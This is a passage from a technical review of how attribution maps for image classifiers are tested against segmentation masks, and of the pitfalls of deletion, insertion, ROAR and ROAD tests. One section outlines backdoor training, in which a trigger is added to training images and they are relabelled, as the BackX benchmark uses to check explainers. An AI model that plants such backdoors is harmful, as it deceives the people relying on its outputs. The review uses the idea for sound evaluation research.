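The same low score can be useful to someone who trusts the method but doubts the model. Moayeri and colleagues sorted their photographs by how much more Grad-CAM attribution fell on the object than on the background. The photographs at the bottom of the list showed ships, where the map highlighted water and coasts, and birds, where it highlighted twigs and branches. The noise experiment, which doesn't depend on Grad-CAM, supports the conclusion that the model relies on the background for ships.

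Individual low scores had pointed to real shortcuts, but the average scores were less informative. The average IoU between Grad-CAM's highlighted region and the object was similar across models that differed widely in their sensitivity to the object, so someone choosing between these models by IoU would have missed the difference.

*Shared Interest* (2021) combines coverage, spill and IoU to sort predictions into eight patterns, with names such as "sufficient subset" and "context dependent". A user can then look through all the predictions in one pattern instead of scrolling through thousands of heatmaps.

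### Grad-CAMO and the neighbouring cells

Drug researchers photograph stained cells and use a neural network's internal activations as a description of each cell, called a morphological profile. They want each profile to describe one particular cell. *Grad-CAMO* (Gopalakrishnan, Ma and Xie, 2024) checks whether it does, in a study of liver cells, by measuring the share of each Grad-CAM map's attribution that falls inside the cell's mask. This share is called the Grad-CAMO score.

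Their three-dimensional image stacks show cells given one of five doses of a drug or none. Cellpose, a segmenter made for cells, outlined 52,311 of them. The researchers cut out a block around each cell and trained a network to predict the dose from the block. The network predicted the dose correctly for 85% of the cells in wells left out of training.

The maps were much less reassuring, with an average score of 0.26 over the test cells. Only 30% of profiles scored above 0.25, the cutoff that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues chose for a meaningful overlap. One map, with the attribution on the central cell, scored 0.94. Another, where the network also used neighbouring cells, scored 0.24, and a third, where it used only a neighbour, scored 0.11. Some maps highlighted background where a person could see nothing relevant.

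The diagnosis is credible because a neighbouring cell predicts the label about as well as the central cell does. All the cells in a well received the same dose, and nothing in the training penalised the network for using the wrong cell. The profiles also clustered by which part of the well the microscope had photographed, which suggests that they contained information about more than the cell.

The cutoff is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how much of the block a typical cell fills, which the paper doesn't report. If a typical cell filled a quarter of the block, an uninformative map would score 0.25. Grad-CAM's coarse grid also spreads some attribution onto neighbours even when the network doesn't use them. Blanking out the neighbours and running the network again would show directly how many predictions depend on them.

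Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest discarding profiles with low scores, which removed roughly 13,000 cells in their case. They also suggest choosing the network's design, including the layer that supplies the profile, by maximising the average score. Using the score to choose the design is riskier, since a layer might score well just because its maps tend to follow cells.

### Helping people

A map that matches the object might help people whether or not it shows what the model uses. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 non-experts. Each participant saw photographs with the label and confidence score from a ResNet-34, and decided whether the label was correct. Most also saw an explanation. Some saw a Grad-CAM map or a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Others saw three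 similar training images or a heatmap from PoolNet, a network that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| PoolNet's object heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

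These figures include images that the researchers altered to fool the classifier. On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant, so a heatmap with no information about the classifier worked about as well as an explanation of it.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people did better on photographs where the map matched the object's box more closely. The strongest correlation with IoU was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, so IoU accounted for about 5% of the variation in how well people did. For Extremal Perturbation, and for both methods on dogs, the correlations with IoU and the pointing game were between −0.12 and 0.07.

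These correlations cover only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. On photographs it labelled wrongly, a good match could do harm. With the altered dog photographs, explanations tended to make people accept the classifier's wrong answers, and the heatmaps often highlighted a rough area of the dog's body without any feature that identified the breed. A map that doesn't help people judge a label could still help them find a shortcut the classifier uses.

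### Planting the evidence

Researchers can avoid assuming that a model uses the object by training it to depend on something they chose. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small version of this test. The training photographs of cars all had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top-left corner, and the photographs of cats had none. The model was right on 98% of test images with the marker added and 63% of clean ones, compared with 86.5% on clean images for a model that had never seen the marker. On marked images, the highest point of the map lay on the marker 96% of the time for a simple saliency map and 100% for Grad-CAM, so these maps would fail any test of overlap with the car.

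On clean images, Grad-CAM still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time, and the saliency map 56% of the time. These peaks may also be correct, because a model that relies on a marker can use its absence as evidence of a cat, but a segmenter would find no object in the corner to match them.

Yang and colleagues built a larger benchmark, BackX, on backdoors. A backdoor is a rule that an attacker trains into a model so that a certain pattern, called the trigger, makes it give a label of the attacker's choice. BackX works as follows:

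1. Add the trigger to some of the training images, change their labels to the chosen one, and train the model.
2. Ask an attribution method to explain why the model gives the chosen label to an image with the trigger.
3. Take the highest-scoring pixels and measure what share of the trigger they cover.
4. Replace those pixels with the ones from the clean original, and check whether the model still gives the chosen label.

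The third step measures trigger recall, which is coverage calculated for the trigger instead of the object. The fourth step checks the map against the model's behaviour. The replacement pixels come from the same photograph, so the edited image stays close to an ordinary one.

Adding a trigger to an image can separate the explainer's errors from the model's. Suppose a model labels a boat correctly, but labels it "dog" when a trigger is added to the sky. If a map for "dog" highlights the boat, the explainer is wrong, because the boat is in both images and only the trigger changed the label. If the map highlights the trigger, the explanation is right and the error is the model's. Scoring the two maps by their overlap with the boat would rank the wrong one higher.

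Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on photographs, small images and traffic signs. Gradient methods and relatives of Integrated Gradients generally beat Grad-CAM and a similar method. This reverses the overlap tests described earlier, where Grad-CAM usually matched objects better than Integrated Gradients did. Part of the reversal is probably due to the triggers, whose patterns are too fine for Grad-CAM's grid. Grad-CAM might do better with a planted cue the size of a boat. On all three datasets, gradient methods did better with absolute values than with signed scores. Surprisingly, more visible triggers were no easier to locate.

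Planting a cue, as Hinns and Martens did with watermarks, tests whether a method can show something the researchers already know about. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) also covers the harder case where the investigator doesn't know the cue and has only images without it. Its planted cues were a tag, a stripe and a blur. Guided Backpropagation did best at showing known cues, but its maps barely change when the model's weights are random, so a map that highlights the tag is weak evidence that the model uses it unless the same method doesn't highlight the tag for a normal model. The blur, like the sepia tone in the earlier example, has no outline that a segment could match.

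### Scoring cause and location separately

The model being explained can itself be a segmentation model, which labels every pixel as "boat", "person" and so on. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for explanations of such models in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*. It separately measures the effects of hiding pixels inside and outside the object.

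Let $s$ be the average probability that the model gives to "boat" inside the boat's mask. The software hides the top fifth of the pixels inside the mask, as ranked by the attribution map, and records the new average, $s_{in}$. It then starts again from the full image, hides the top fifth of the pixels outside the mask, and records $s_{out}$. The two scores are

$$\text{target drop} = \frac{s - s_{in}}{s}, \qquad \text{off-target drop} = \frac{s - s_{out}}{s}$$

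If $s$ is 0.8, $s_{in}$ is 0.4 and $s_{out}$ is 0.72, the target drop is 0.5 and the off-target drop is 0.1. A large target drop means that the map highlights the pixels on the boat that matter to the model. IoU can't measure this, because it weights every pixel of the boat equally.

Sakib and colleagues compared explanations of three segmentation models on two collections of photographs. A method that hides one square of a grid at a time and records the change in $s$ produced the largest target drops and the smallest off-target effects. It had an advantage on the target drop because it ranks regions by nearly the same measurement. A gradient method was faster, and its maps changed less when the researchers altered the image slightly. The researchers' own method combines the two, and its results fell between theirs. It had a larger target drop than the gradient method in all 17 sets of runs.

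They treat a large off-target effect as a fault in the explanation, called leakage, which raises the problem of the four cases again. Suppose the model needs the water to recognise the boat. A faithful map ranks the water highest among the pixels outside the boat, and hiding it makes $s$ fall sharply. A poor map ranks the sky highest, and hiding the sky doesn't lower $s$, so the poor map gets the better score. A small off-target effect is evidence of a good explainer only if the model doesn't use the surroundings.

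Hiding pixels outside the object can also raise the model's confidence in the label. For DeepLabV3, one of the three models, the gradient method's average off-target effect on Pascal VOC was about 2.57, ignoring the sign. A drop can't exceed 1, because a probability can't fall below zero, so confidence must have risen a lot in at least some images. In those images, the hidden pixels had been counting against the label.

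### Training a model to match the mask

In all these tests, the model stays the same while researchers judge its explanation. If they instead train the model to produce maps that match objects, a better score may mean the model has started to use the object.

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, do this by adding a term to the usual training loss. For each training image, they make a Grad-CAM map with values between 0 and 1, and calculate its mean inside the object's mask ($\alpha$) and outside it ($\beta$). Training then minimises

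$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\beta_b - \alpha_b)$$

where $B$ is the number of images in a batch and $\lambda$, set to 1 in the experiments, controls the strength of the new term. If a map has a mean of 0.3 on the boat and 0.5 elsewhere, the term is 0.2. If training changes these to 0.8 and 0.1, the term falls to −0.7. The finished model needs neither masks nor extra computation.

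Hundal and colleagues trained six networks on breast ultrasound scans and images of pets and flowers. The table shows the results, in percent, for two of the networks under ordinary training and under CAMAL.

| Network and images | IoU, ordinary | IoU, CAMAL | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ultrasound | 14.4 | 33.9 | 80.1 | 84.1 |
| ResNet-18, pets | 10.8 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 78.2 |
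| ResNet-18, flowers | 9.6 | 70.0 | 90.1 | 92.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ultrasound | 4.2 | 44.0 | 70.3 | 82.3 |
| ViT-B/16, pets | 7.9 | 79.9 | 86.6 | 84.0 |
| ViT-B/16, flowers | 5.6 | 80.8 | 88.6 | 93.8 |

IoU rose enormously in all 18 combinations of network and dataset. Average accuracy rose in 16 of them, usually by a few points.

Hundal and colleagues measured faithfulness with deletion and insertion tests. CAMAL improved on ordinary training in both, lowering the deletion area by 13.6% and raising the insertion area by 6.4%. The gain of over 35% in the paper's abstract is relative to networks trained to match regions suggested by CLIP, where the differences were 39% and 35.3%. The CLIP regions were poor training targets, and on pets the ResNet trained with them produced maps with an IoU of only 2.5%, lower than with ordinary training.

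The networks trained with CLIP's regions also show that IoU and accuracy are only loosely connected. Their IoU never exceeded 12.5%, while CAMAL's ranged from about 34% to 81%, yet CAMAL was more accurate in only half of the 18 combinations. Hundal and colleagues also trained agents to play four scenarios based on the video game Doom. CAMAL greatly improved the match between maps and targets, but the gain in game scores was not statistically significant.

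The improvement in faithfulness suggests that some of the change in the networks is real. But the new term rewards a good Grad-CAM map, which isn't quite the same as using the object. Each cell in a network's last grid can draw on a wide area of the image, so the cells over the boat can carry information about the water. A network could satisfy the term by moving its evidence about the background into those cells. It would help to check the trained networks with a method not used in training, and to change the backgrounds and see whether the predictions change.

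Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*, took this kind of training further by applying the usual segmentation loss to LRP heatmaps until the heatmaps worked as segmentations. With few hand-drawn outlines, the classifiers outperformed comparable segmentation networks by up to 10 points of IoU on Pascal VOC, and their classification didn't get worse. LRP roughly conserves the class score, so lowering the map for an absent class also lowers that class's score. But training can still move the scores around within the map. An excellent outline from such a model shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that the classification depends on everything inside the outline.

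A dataset with planted shortcuts would test training with masks more strictly. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a suitable one, with pictures of clothing placed on photographic backgrounds. The label can be correlated with a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. Training with masks could plausibly steer a network away from the square or the background. But the colour cast also covers the clothing, so a network could rely entirely on that colour and still have a map that lies wholly inside the mask.

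## Can deletion and insertion tests be trusted when the regions are object-shaped?

A match score can't show whether a classifier used the boat or the water, so researchers also run deletion tests, in which they change the photograph and record the effect on the classifier's output.

Deleting a dog from a photograph requires filling the area with something else, so the classifier's score reflects the loss of the dog, the fill, and the shape of the filled area. The shape rarely matters much when the area is a square patch, but a region from a segmenter keeps the dog's outline, which may still indicate a dog.

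### The outline that stays behind

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) show in *Noise or Signal* how much an object's outline can matter. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then hid the objects by blacking out either their exact shape or the whole box around them. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 55.8% of the images correctly when the shape was blacked out and 34.0% when the box was. Random guessing would get 11.1% right.

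This gap of 21.8 points overstates how much the outline helps, because the box also hides the background in its corners. (The paper's text gives the gap as about 13%, which doesn't match its table.) Another of the paper's networks allows a cleaner comparison, because it was trained on photographs with random backgrounds and so had no reason to rely on the background. It scored 26.7% with black outlines and 15.3% with black boxes. The extra background can hardly explain that difference, so most of it probably comes from the outline, or from slivers of the object that the outlining algorithm missed.

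A classifier may keep its label after an object-shaped region is deleted because it recognises the silhouette. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that it had relied on the surroundings.

LIME's default fill, which paints each hidden segment in its own average colour, leaves even more information behind. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. With all but one segment hidden, the probability was still 77% using average colours, but 9% using black. Average colours differ slightly between segments, so the edges between segments survive, and these often follow the edges of objects. Small segments make this worse because their colour tends to be even already. Black removes the edges between hidden segments, but using it assumes that the classifier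 doesn't associate black with any particular class.

### Information in the pixels and in the mask

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes this leak exactly, by analysing ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a test that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image, trains a new classifier on what is left, and records its accuracy. A steep fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method. The new classifier has trained on images with the removed pixels filled in, so the fall can't be due to such images being unfamiliar.

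The new classifier can, however, learn to read the filled area. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels, and $x'$ the image after filling. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the amount, in bits, that knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. A vertical bar marks something already known. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side largely determines how accurate the new classifier can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask alone. The third, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is the class information the mask would add to the filled image. If the filled area is plainly visible, the mask adds nothing, so the mitigator is zero and all of the mask's class information leaks into the test.

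In their two-class example, the object is on either the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the software paints it black. The remaining pixels add no information beyond what the mask reveals, so the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits. The total is 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy, so the correct map gets the worst possible result. If the filling were invisible, the mitigator would be 1 bit and the total would be 0.

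The leak is large on real images too. Rong and colleagues trained a network only on the masks for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one that saw the full images. These masks came from gradient methods that rank pixels one by one. A clean outline of a dog is easier for a person to recognise than such a mask, and probably for a network too.

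### ROAD

Their remedy is to make the filled area hard to find. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on one another, so the software solves them together. It then adds a little random noise. ROAD (RemOve And Debias) fills in missing pixels this way and skips the retraining.

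Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first or least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first or least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
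| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels are filled with a fixed colour, switching from removing the most relevant pixels first to removing the least relevant first could turn the best-ranked method into the worst. With ROAD's filling, the two orders give mostly similar rankings, and retraining hardly changes them. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Some differences between the two orders remained, but Rong and colleagues don't think these are necessarily a fault, since a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

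ROAD probably works less well for whole objects. Rong and colleagues confirmed that a network had trouble finding the filled pixels, but they had removed pixels at random, so many missing pixels still had real neighbours. Pixels in the middle of a dog-sized hole have no real neighbours, and the equations spread colours inward from the rim to produce a smooth, dog-shaped patch that should be easy to spot against grass. Anyone using ROAD with SAM's masks should first repeat the check on those masks.

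A generative model could paint realistic grass instead, but it may also restore the evidence that was removed. If the hidden region is a dog's snout, the most natural replacement is another snout. Xiao and colleagues had a similar concern and avoided such models, which might fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

### Breaking the mask into pieces

A mask's outline can matter even when the model isn't retrained. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) tested an unmodified ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly. They first hid each object with a mask of its exact shape. They then cut the mask into four quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner, and repeated the test. The rearranged mask covers the same area, but its shape no longer matches the object.

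Accuracy should be higher with the broken mask, because it reveals parts of the object. But if the outline helps the classifier, accuracy with the intact mask will also be fairly high, and the difference will be small. For sunglasses and obelisks, the difference was much smaller with black or grey paint than with the paper's own masking method. Colour contributes to this, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. For T-shirts the difference could be negative, meaning the classifier did better with the whole shirt hidden than with parts of it visible.

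Fill colour can also mislead in the other direction. When the birds were painted black, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, and a bee-eater for a kite or a vulture. A researcher might conclude that the background had not helped the network recognise these birds, when the paint had made them look like other species.

Their alternative, *layer masking*, runs a convolutional network on the visible part of the image only. For a layer $g$ whose filter is $k$ cells wide, with input $x$ and mask $m$ (1 for visible cells, 0 for hidden ones), the new layer is

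$$g_m(x, m) = \big(g(\mathrm{Pad}_k(x,m)),\ \mathrm{MaxPool}_k(m)\big)$$

The padding step erases the hidden cells, then fills a strip along the edge of the hole with averages of neighbouring cells. Without this strip, the hole would have a sharp border that activates the network's edge detectors. The second step updates the mask so that an output cell counts as visible if any of its inputs was visible. Finally, the network averages over the visible cells only.

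On average, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with intact masks and the highest with broken ones, which suggests that it reduces both the leak and the damage done by unnatural paint. It also made LIME's explanations more accurate. Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out the 20 segments that LIME ranked highest and measured how often the network was still right (lower is better). With Quickshift superpixels, accuracy was 57% when LIME used black paint, 35% with grey and 23% with layer masking. The result is more convincing because the test used grey paint, which should have favoured the grey version of LIME.

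Layer masking still has limits. Each layer with a filter three cells wide shrinks the hole by one cell on every side, so the hole left by a small segment soon fills with values derived from its surroundings. The method also requires access to the network's layers, so it can't be used on models that return only an answer.

### When any hole changes the answer

Even a hole with a meaningless shape can change the prediction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes convolutional networks that gave the wrong class when a small part of an image was hidden, whichever part it was. It also found that this bias could make LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones. Scattered square holes are especially bad because they look like a maze or a crossword, both of which are ImageNet classes. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out small squares, a ResNet-50 lost accuracy faster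 when they chose the squares at random than when they started with the most important ones, because important squares tend to lie together and look less like a maze.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when irrelevant areas were hidden and the tumour was left visible. If hiding any region pushes the prediction towards "healthy", a deletion test will make every region of a tumour scan look important and every region of a healthy scan look unimportant.

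They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and on complete images. Their correction, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a small linear layer after it. The layer learns to map the scores for a masked image to the class predicted for the complete image. On brain scans, MCal improved the explanations from both LIME and SHAP. But the layer receives only the class scores, so it can't distinguish a dog-shaped hole from any other hole that produces the same scores.

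Vision transformers don't need a fill colour, because they split the image into square patches, called tokens, and can run with some of them missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes this as a more natural way to remove part of an image than painting over it. But a patch can contain both dog and lawn, so removing whole patches only approximates removing a segment. The remaining tokens also carry their positions, so in principle the transformer can still detect the rough shape of the missing region.

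### Why processing a map can't add evidence

If snapping a finished attribution map to SAM's segments improves its deletion score, the new map doesn't necessarily reflect the classifier better. Song, Cha and Seo (2026) show why in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*.

Let $X$ be the photograph, $A$ the map, and $Z$ everything that went into the map from the model's side, meaning the classifier and the attribution method. Let $\tilde{A}$ be a version of $A$ that someone has processed without consulting the classifier. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, gives

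$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

In words, for a given photograph, the processed map can't contain more information about the classifier than the original did.

Yet such processing usually improved the scores when Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps or applied max-pooling, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby. They made 81 comparisons for each combination of test and processing method, covering three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and max-pooling in 74. With ROAD, the numbers were 78 and 76, so ROAD's way of filling in removed pixels didn't solve this problem. Scores for Grad-CAM's maps, which are already smooth, showed no clear pattern.

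The cause seems to be the shape of the removed area. In a separate test on bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random. The retrained classifier was right 71.0% of the time when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28.2% when they removed a single rectangle. Lower accuracy counts as a better score, but they chose both areas without using a classifier, so the rectangle's much better score isn't evidence about how a classifier works. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, whereas a solid block removes a whole part of the bird.

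The theorem also covers processing that uses the photograph, so it applies to snapping a map to SAM's outlines. If $S$ is the snapped map, then

$$I(Z; S \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

Of the two dog classifiers described earlier, one relies on the head and the other on the body. If each is equally likely to have produced a map, whether the map peaks on the head or the flank gives 1 bit of information about which classifier produced it. Snapping can't add to that information. It preserves the bit if it returns the head in one case and the body in the other, and loses it if it returns the whole dog in both.

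The deletion score may still improve, because segments are solid blocks. Suppose a boat classifier uses only the sail, and a faithful map highlights it. After ROAR removes the sail, the retrained classifier can learn to use the hull and stay fairly accurate. If the map is snapped to the whole boat, ROAR removes the hull too, so accuracy falls further and the score improves, although the map no longer shows that the original classifier used the sail. Song and colleagues didn't test segments, so the size of this effect is unknown.

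The theorem doesn't apply to every method that uses segments. Explain Any Concept and DSEG-LIME run the model being explained with some segments hidden, which provides new evidence about that model.

Snapping can still be useful, because a map's usefulness depends on more than how much information it contains. If software shuffled a map's pixels in a fixed, known order, the map would keep all its information, but nobody could read it. Snapping can do the opposite, losing some information while making the rest much easier to use. The loss may not matter much, since the lost information can include noise and quirks of the attribution method. But the researcher can't cite the better score as proof that the snapped map is more faithful.

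The same bias weakens comparisons between attribution methods. Kim and colleagues support Spectral Integrated Gradients with deletion and insertion tests, ROAR, ROAD and overlap with SAM 2's masks, and regard the agreement as strong evidence. Their method uses the classifier, so its maps may well be more informative. But they designed it to produce less noisy maps, and ROAR and ROAD both tend to give smooth maps better scores, so those two results aren't independent confirmations.

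### Matching the area

Segments also differ in size, which can change a deletion score even when the ranking contains no information. For example, a classifier's score might be the share of the image that is visible, and the image might have four segments covering 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of it. Removing them from largest to smallest gives scores of 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. If each removal counts as one step, the area under this curve is 0.375. In the opposite order it is 0.625. The first ranking looks far better, though it only sorts the segments by size. If the horizontal axis shows the share of pixels removed instead, both areas are 0.5.

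The usual control is to remove the same amount at random. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) does this by deleting an equal number of randomly chosen items. For segments, the random region should have the same area, and the result for scattered pixels and rectangles shows that it should be equally compact. A few extra deletions can then help to separate the effects of paint, content and outline, as in this invented example:

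| Painted black | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| A dog-shaped area of lawn | 0.80 |
| The dog, along its outline | 0.50 |
| The whole box around the dog | 0.15 |
| The corners of the box, with the dog visible | 0.80 |

Painting over the dog-shaped patch of lawn lowers the score by 0.10, so about 0.30 of the 0.40 drop for the dog comes from losing the dog itself. Extending the hole from the dog to the full box lowers the score by another 0.35. Painting only the corners lowers it by 0.10, so the dog's outline had probably been keeping the score about 0.25 higher. These are rough estimates because the effects may not be additive. The hole in the lawn may also look like a second dog, so that deletion is worth repeating with a broken mask.

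### A classifier trained on segments

Many of these problems arise because the classifier has never seen an image with a piece missing. A possible reply is to build a classifier that works on separate segments from the start. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, did so with SEG-MIL-CBM. CLIP picks concepts that suit the photograph, a detector called Grounding DINO finds them, and SAM outlines them. Each segment becomes a separate masked image. The network turns segment $i$ into a list of features, scores it for each class $y$, and adds up the results:

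$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\, g_{i,y}$$

Here $g_{i,y}$ is the segment's score for the class, $\alpha_{i,y}$ is its attention weight, and the weights for each class sum to 1. If the bird has a weight of 0.7 and a score of 4, and the water has a weight of 0.3 and a score of 1, they contribute 2.8 and 0.3 to a total of 3.1. These contributions are the explanation, apart from a constant for the class as a whole. The prediction already consists of segment scores, so no separate heatmap has to be aligned with the segments.

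For the deletion test, Eisenberg and colleagues set a segment's features to zero and recalculated everything else. They did this on 3,000 bird photographs and compared several rankings.

| Ranking of segments | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Top segment alone keeps the label | Removing the top five changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the prediction | 0.444 | 0.670 | 90.5% | 22.2% |
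| Attention weight only | 0.445 | 0.670 | 90.5% | 22.2% |
| Size of the segment | 0.475 | 0.657 | 84.8% | 18.3% |
| Random, with matched area | 0.497 | 0.647 | 83.3% | 15.7% |
| Random | 0.555 | 0.620 | 68.2% | 6.9% |

On all four measures, the matched-area control accounts for more than half of the model's advantage over a purely random ranking. The model still has a real advantage over the control, such as 22.2% against 15.7% in the last column. But sorting the segments by size, which requires no knowledge of the classifier, also does well.

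SEG-MIL-CBM does not paint over pixels during the test, and it was trained on masked segments. Deleting a bird's features also deletes the bird's outline from that segment, but the outline can remain in other segments. If the water is its own segment, for example, its mask has a bird-shaped hole. Segments can also overlap, since the software merges only those that overlap heavily, so a segment showing the head may remain after the segment showing the whole bird is deleted. Overlap may help explain why a single random segment was enough to keep the label in 68.2% of the photographs.

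Zero is not a perfectly neutral value either, because under the paper's formulas a segment with zero features still receives some attention and a constant score. It therefore affects the total much as a fill colour would. A photograph with most of its segments set to zero also differs from the complete sets of segments used in training.

The larger limitation is that SEG-MIL-CBM can explain only its own predictions. Someone who needs to audit an existing ResNet would have to replace it with SEG-MIL-CBM, and may lose some accuracy. With the same CLIP backbone, SEG-MIL-CBM classified 77.4% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 81.0% for an ordinary linear classifier. On ImageNet, the figures were 78.5% and 80.2%.

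## When does the segmenter itself mislead?

In the tiny photograph used to explain pooling, the map gave 40 units of credit to the boat, 49 to the water and 11 to the sky. Those totals depend on the segmenter outlining all three correctly. The table shows the totals the same map would give if the segmenter got the water wrong.

| The segmenter | Resulting scores | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
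| misses the water | boat 40, sky 11 | The boat has 78% of the credit |
| merges the water with the boat | boat and water 89, sky 11 | One large object explains nearly everything |
| splits the water into five equal pieces | boat 40, sky 11, each piece of water 9.8 | Every piece of water matters less than the sky |
| names the water "ice" | "ice" 49, boat 40, sky 11 | The classifier relies on ice |

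A segmenter's errors change the explanation even when the classifier and the map stay the same. If the segmenter misses a region, that region can't receive credit. If it merges regions, credit spreads to things that should get none. If it splits a region, the credit is divided among the parts, and if it mislabels a region, the credit is reported under the wrong name.

Methods that hide segments have the same problem, and a good fit doesn't reveal it. Suppose LIME explains the sailing boat from the earlier example, but the segmenter misses the water, which therefore stays visible in every copy. The classifier's scores are 0.3 with neither part of the boat, 0.5 with only the sail, 0.7 with only the hull and 0.9 with both. The linear model $0.3 + 0.4 \times \text{hull} + 0.2 \times \text{sail}$ reproduces them perfectly. The water's contribution is in the constant, 0.3, which explanations seldom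 show.

Current segmenters sometimes merge distinct regions or split one object into several, including on ordinary photographs. *Retrieve and Segment* (2026) shows both errors in SAM 2.1's masks, though it found that the masks follow object boundaries much more closely than square patches do.

### Person, shirt or button

Two segmentations can also differ without either being wrong, since a button, a shirt and the person wearing it are all valid segments. This choice of granularity can change which object ranks first, as in this invented photograph of a man and a dog:

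| Segment | Pixels | Sum of attribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole man | 2,000 | 40 | 0.02 |
| His shirt, with the button | 600 | 24 | 0.04 |
| The button | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Dog | 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 |

Ranked by sum, the man comes first if the segmenter returns him whole, but the dog comes first if it splits him into his shirt and the rest of him (16 units). Ranked by mean, the dog is above the whole man but below his shirt, and the button is highest.

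*UnSAMv2* (2025) criticises SAM for leaving the user to choose among its three masks and for offering no levels of detail between them. In an explanation, software usually chooses by a fixed rule, such as the highest confidence or the largest mask. Neither rule accounts for the level of detail at which the classifier works, so it makes sense to score the picture at two levels and say which level each ranking refers to.

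### Evidence without an outline

Changing the granularity doesn't help when the classifier's evidence isn't an object. A classifier might recognise zebras by their stripes or by their shape, and the explanation would highlight the zebra's mask in both cases. To find out which the classifier uses, a researcher has to change the stripes and keep the outline the same.

Relations between objects are even harder to explain with segments. Suppose a classifier gives "horse riding" a score of 0.9 when a person and a horse are both visible, and 0 when either is hidden. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.45. The values are the same whether the classifier needs the person to be on top of the horse or only needs both to be in the picture. Hiding segments can't distinguish these cases, but moving the person to the ground beside the horse would.

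Some lighting effects, such as shadows and reflections, have an edge and a name, but others, such as the warm light of a sunset, cover the whole scene. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, measured how often SAM 3 returns at least one confident detection for different kinds of phrase, using images that contained what the phrase described. The median was 99% for objects and other ordinary categories, 91% for shadows, glass and mirrors, 2% for phrases about how an object relates to its scene, such as "camouflaged object", and practically zero for edges and skeletons (the centre lines of shapes). If a classifier relied on something in the last two groups, a list of SAM 3's named segments would probably not include it.

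### LIME on scanned documents

Scanned pages contain few objects in the usual sense, so they show how much an explanation depends on suitable regions. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, from September 2026, compares several ways of dividing a page for LIME. The researchers used a ResNet-50 trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the model often confused.

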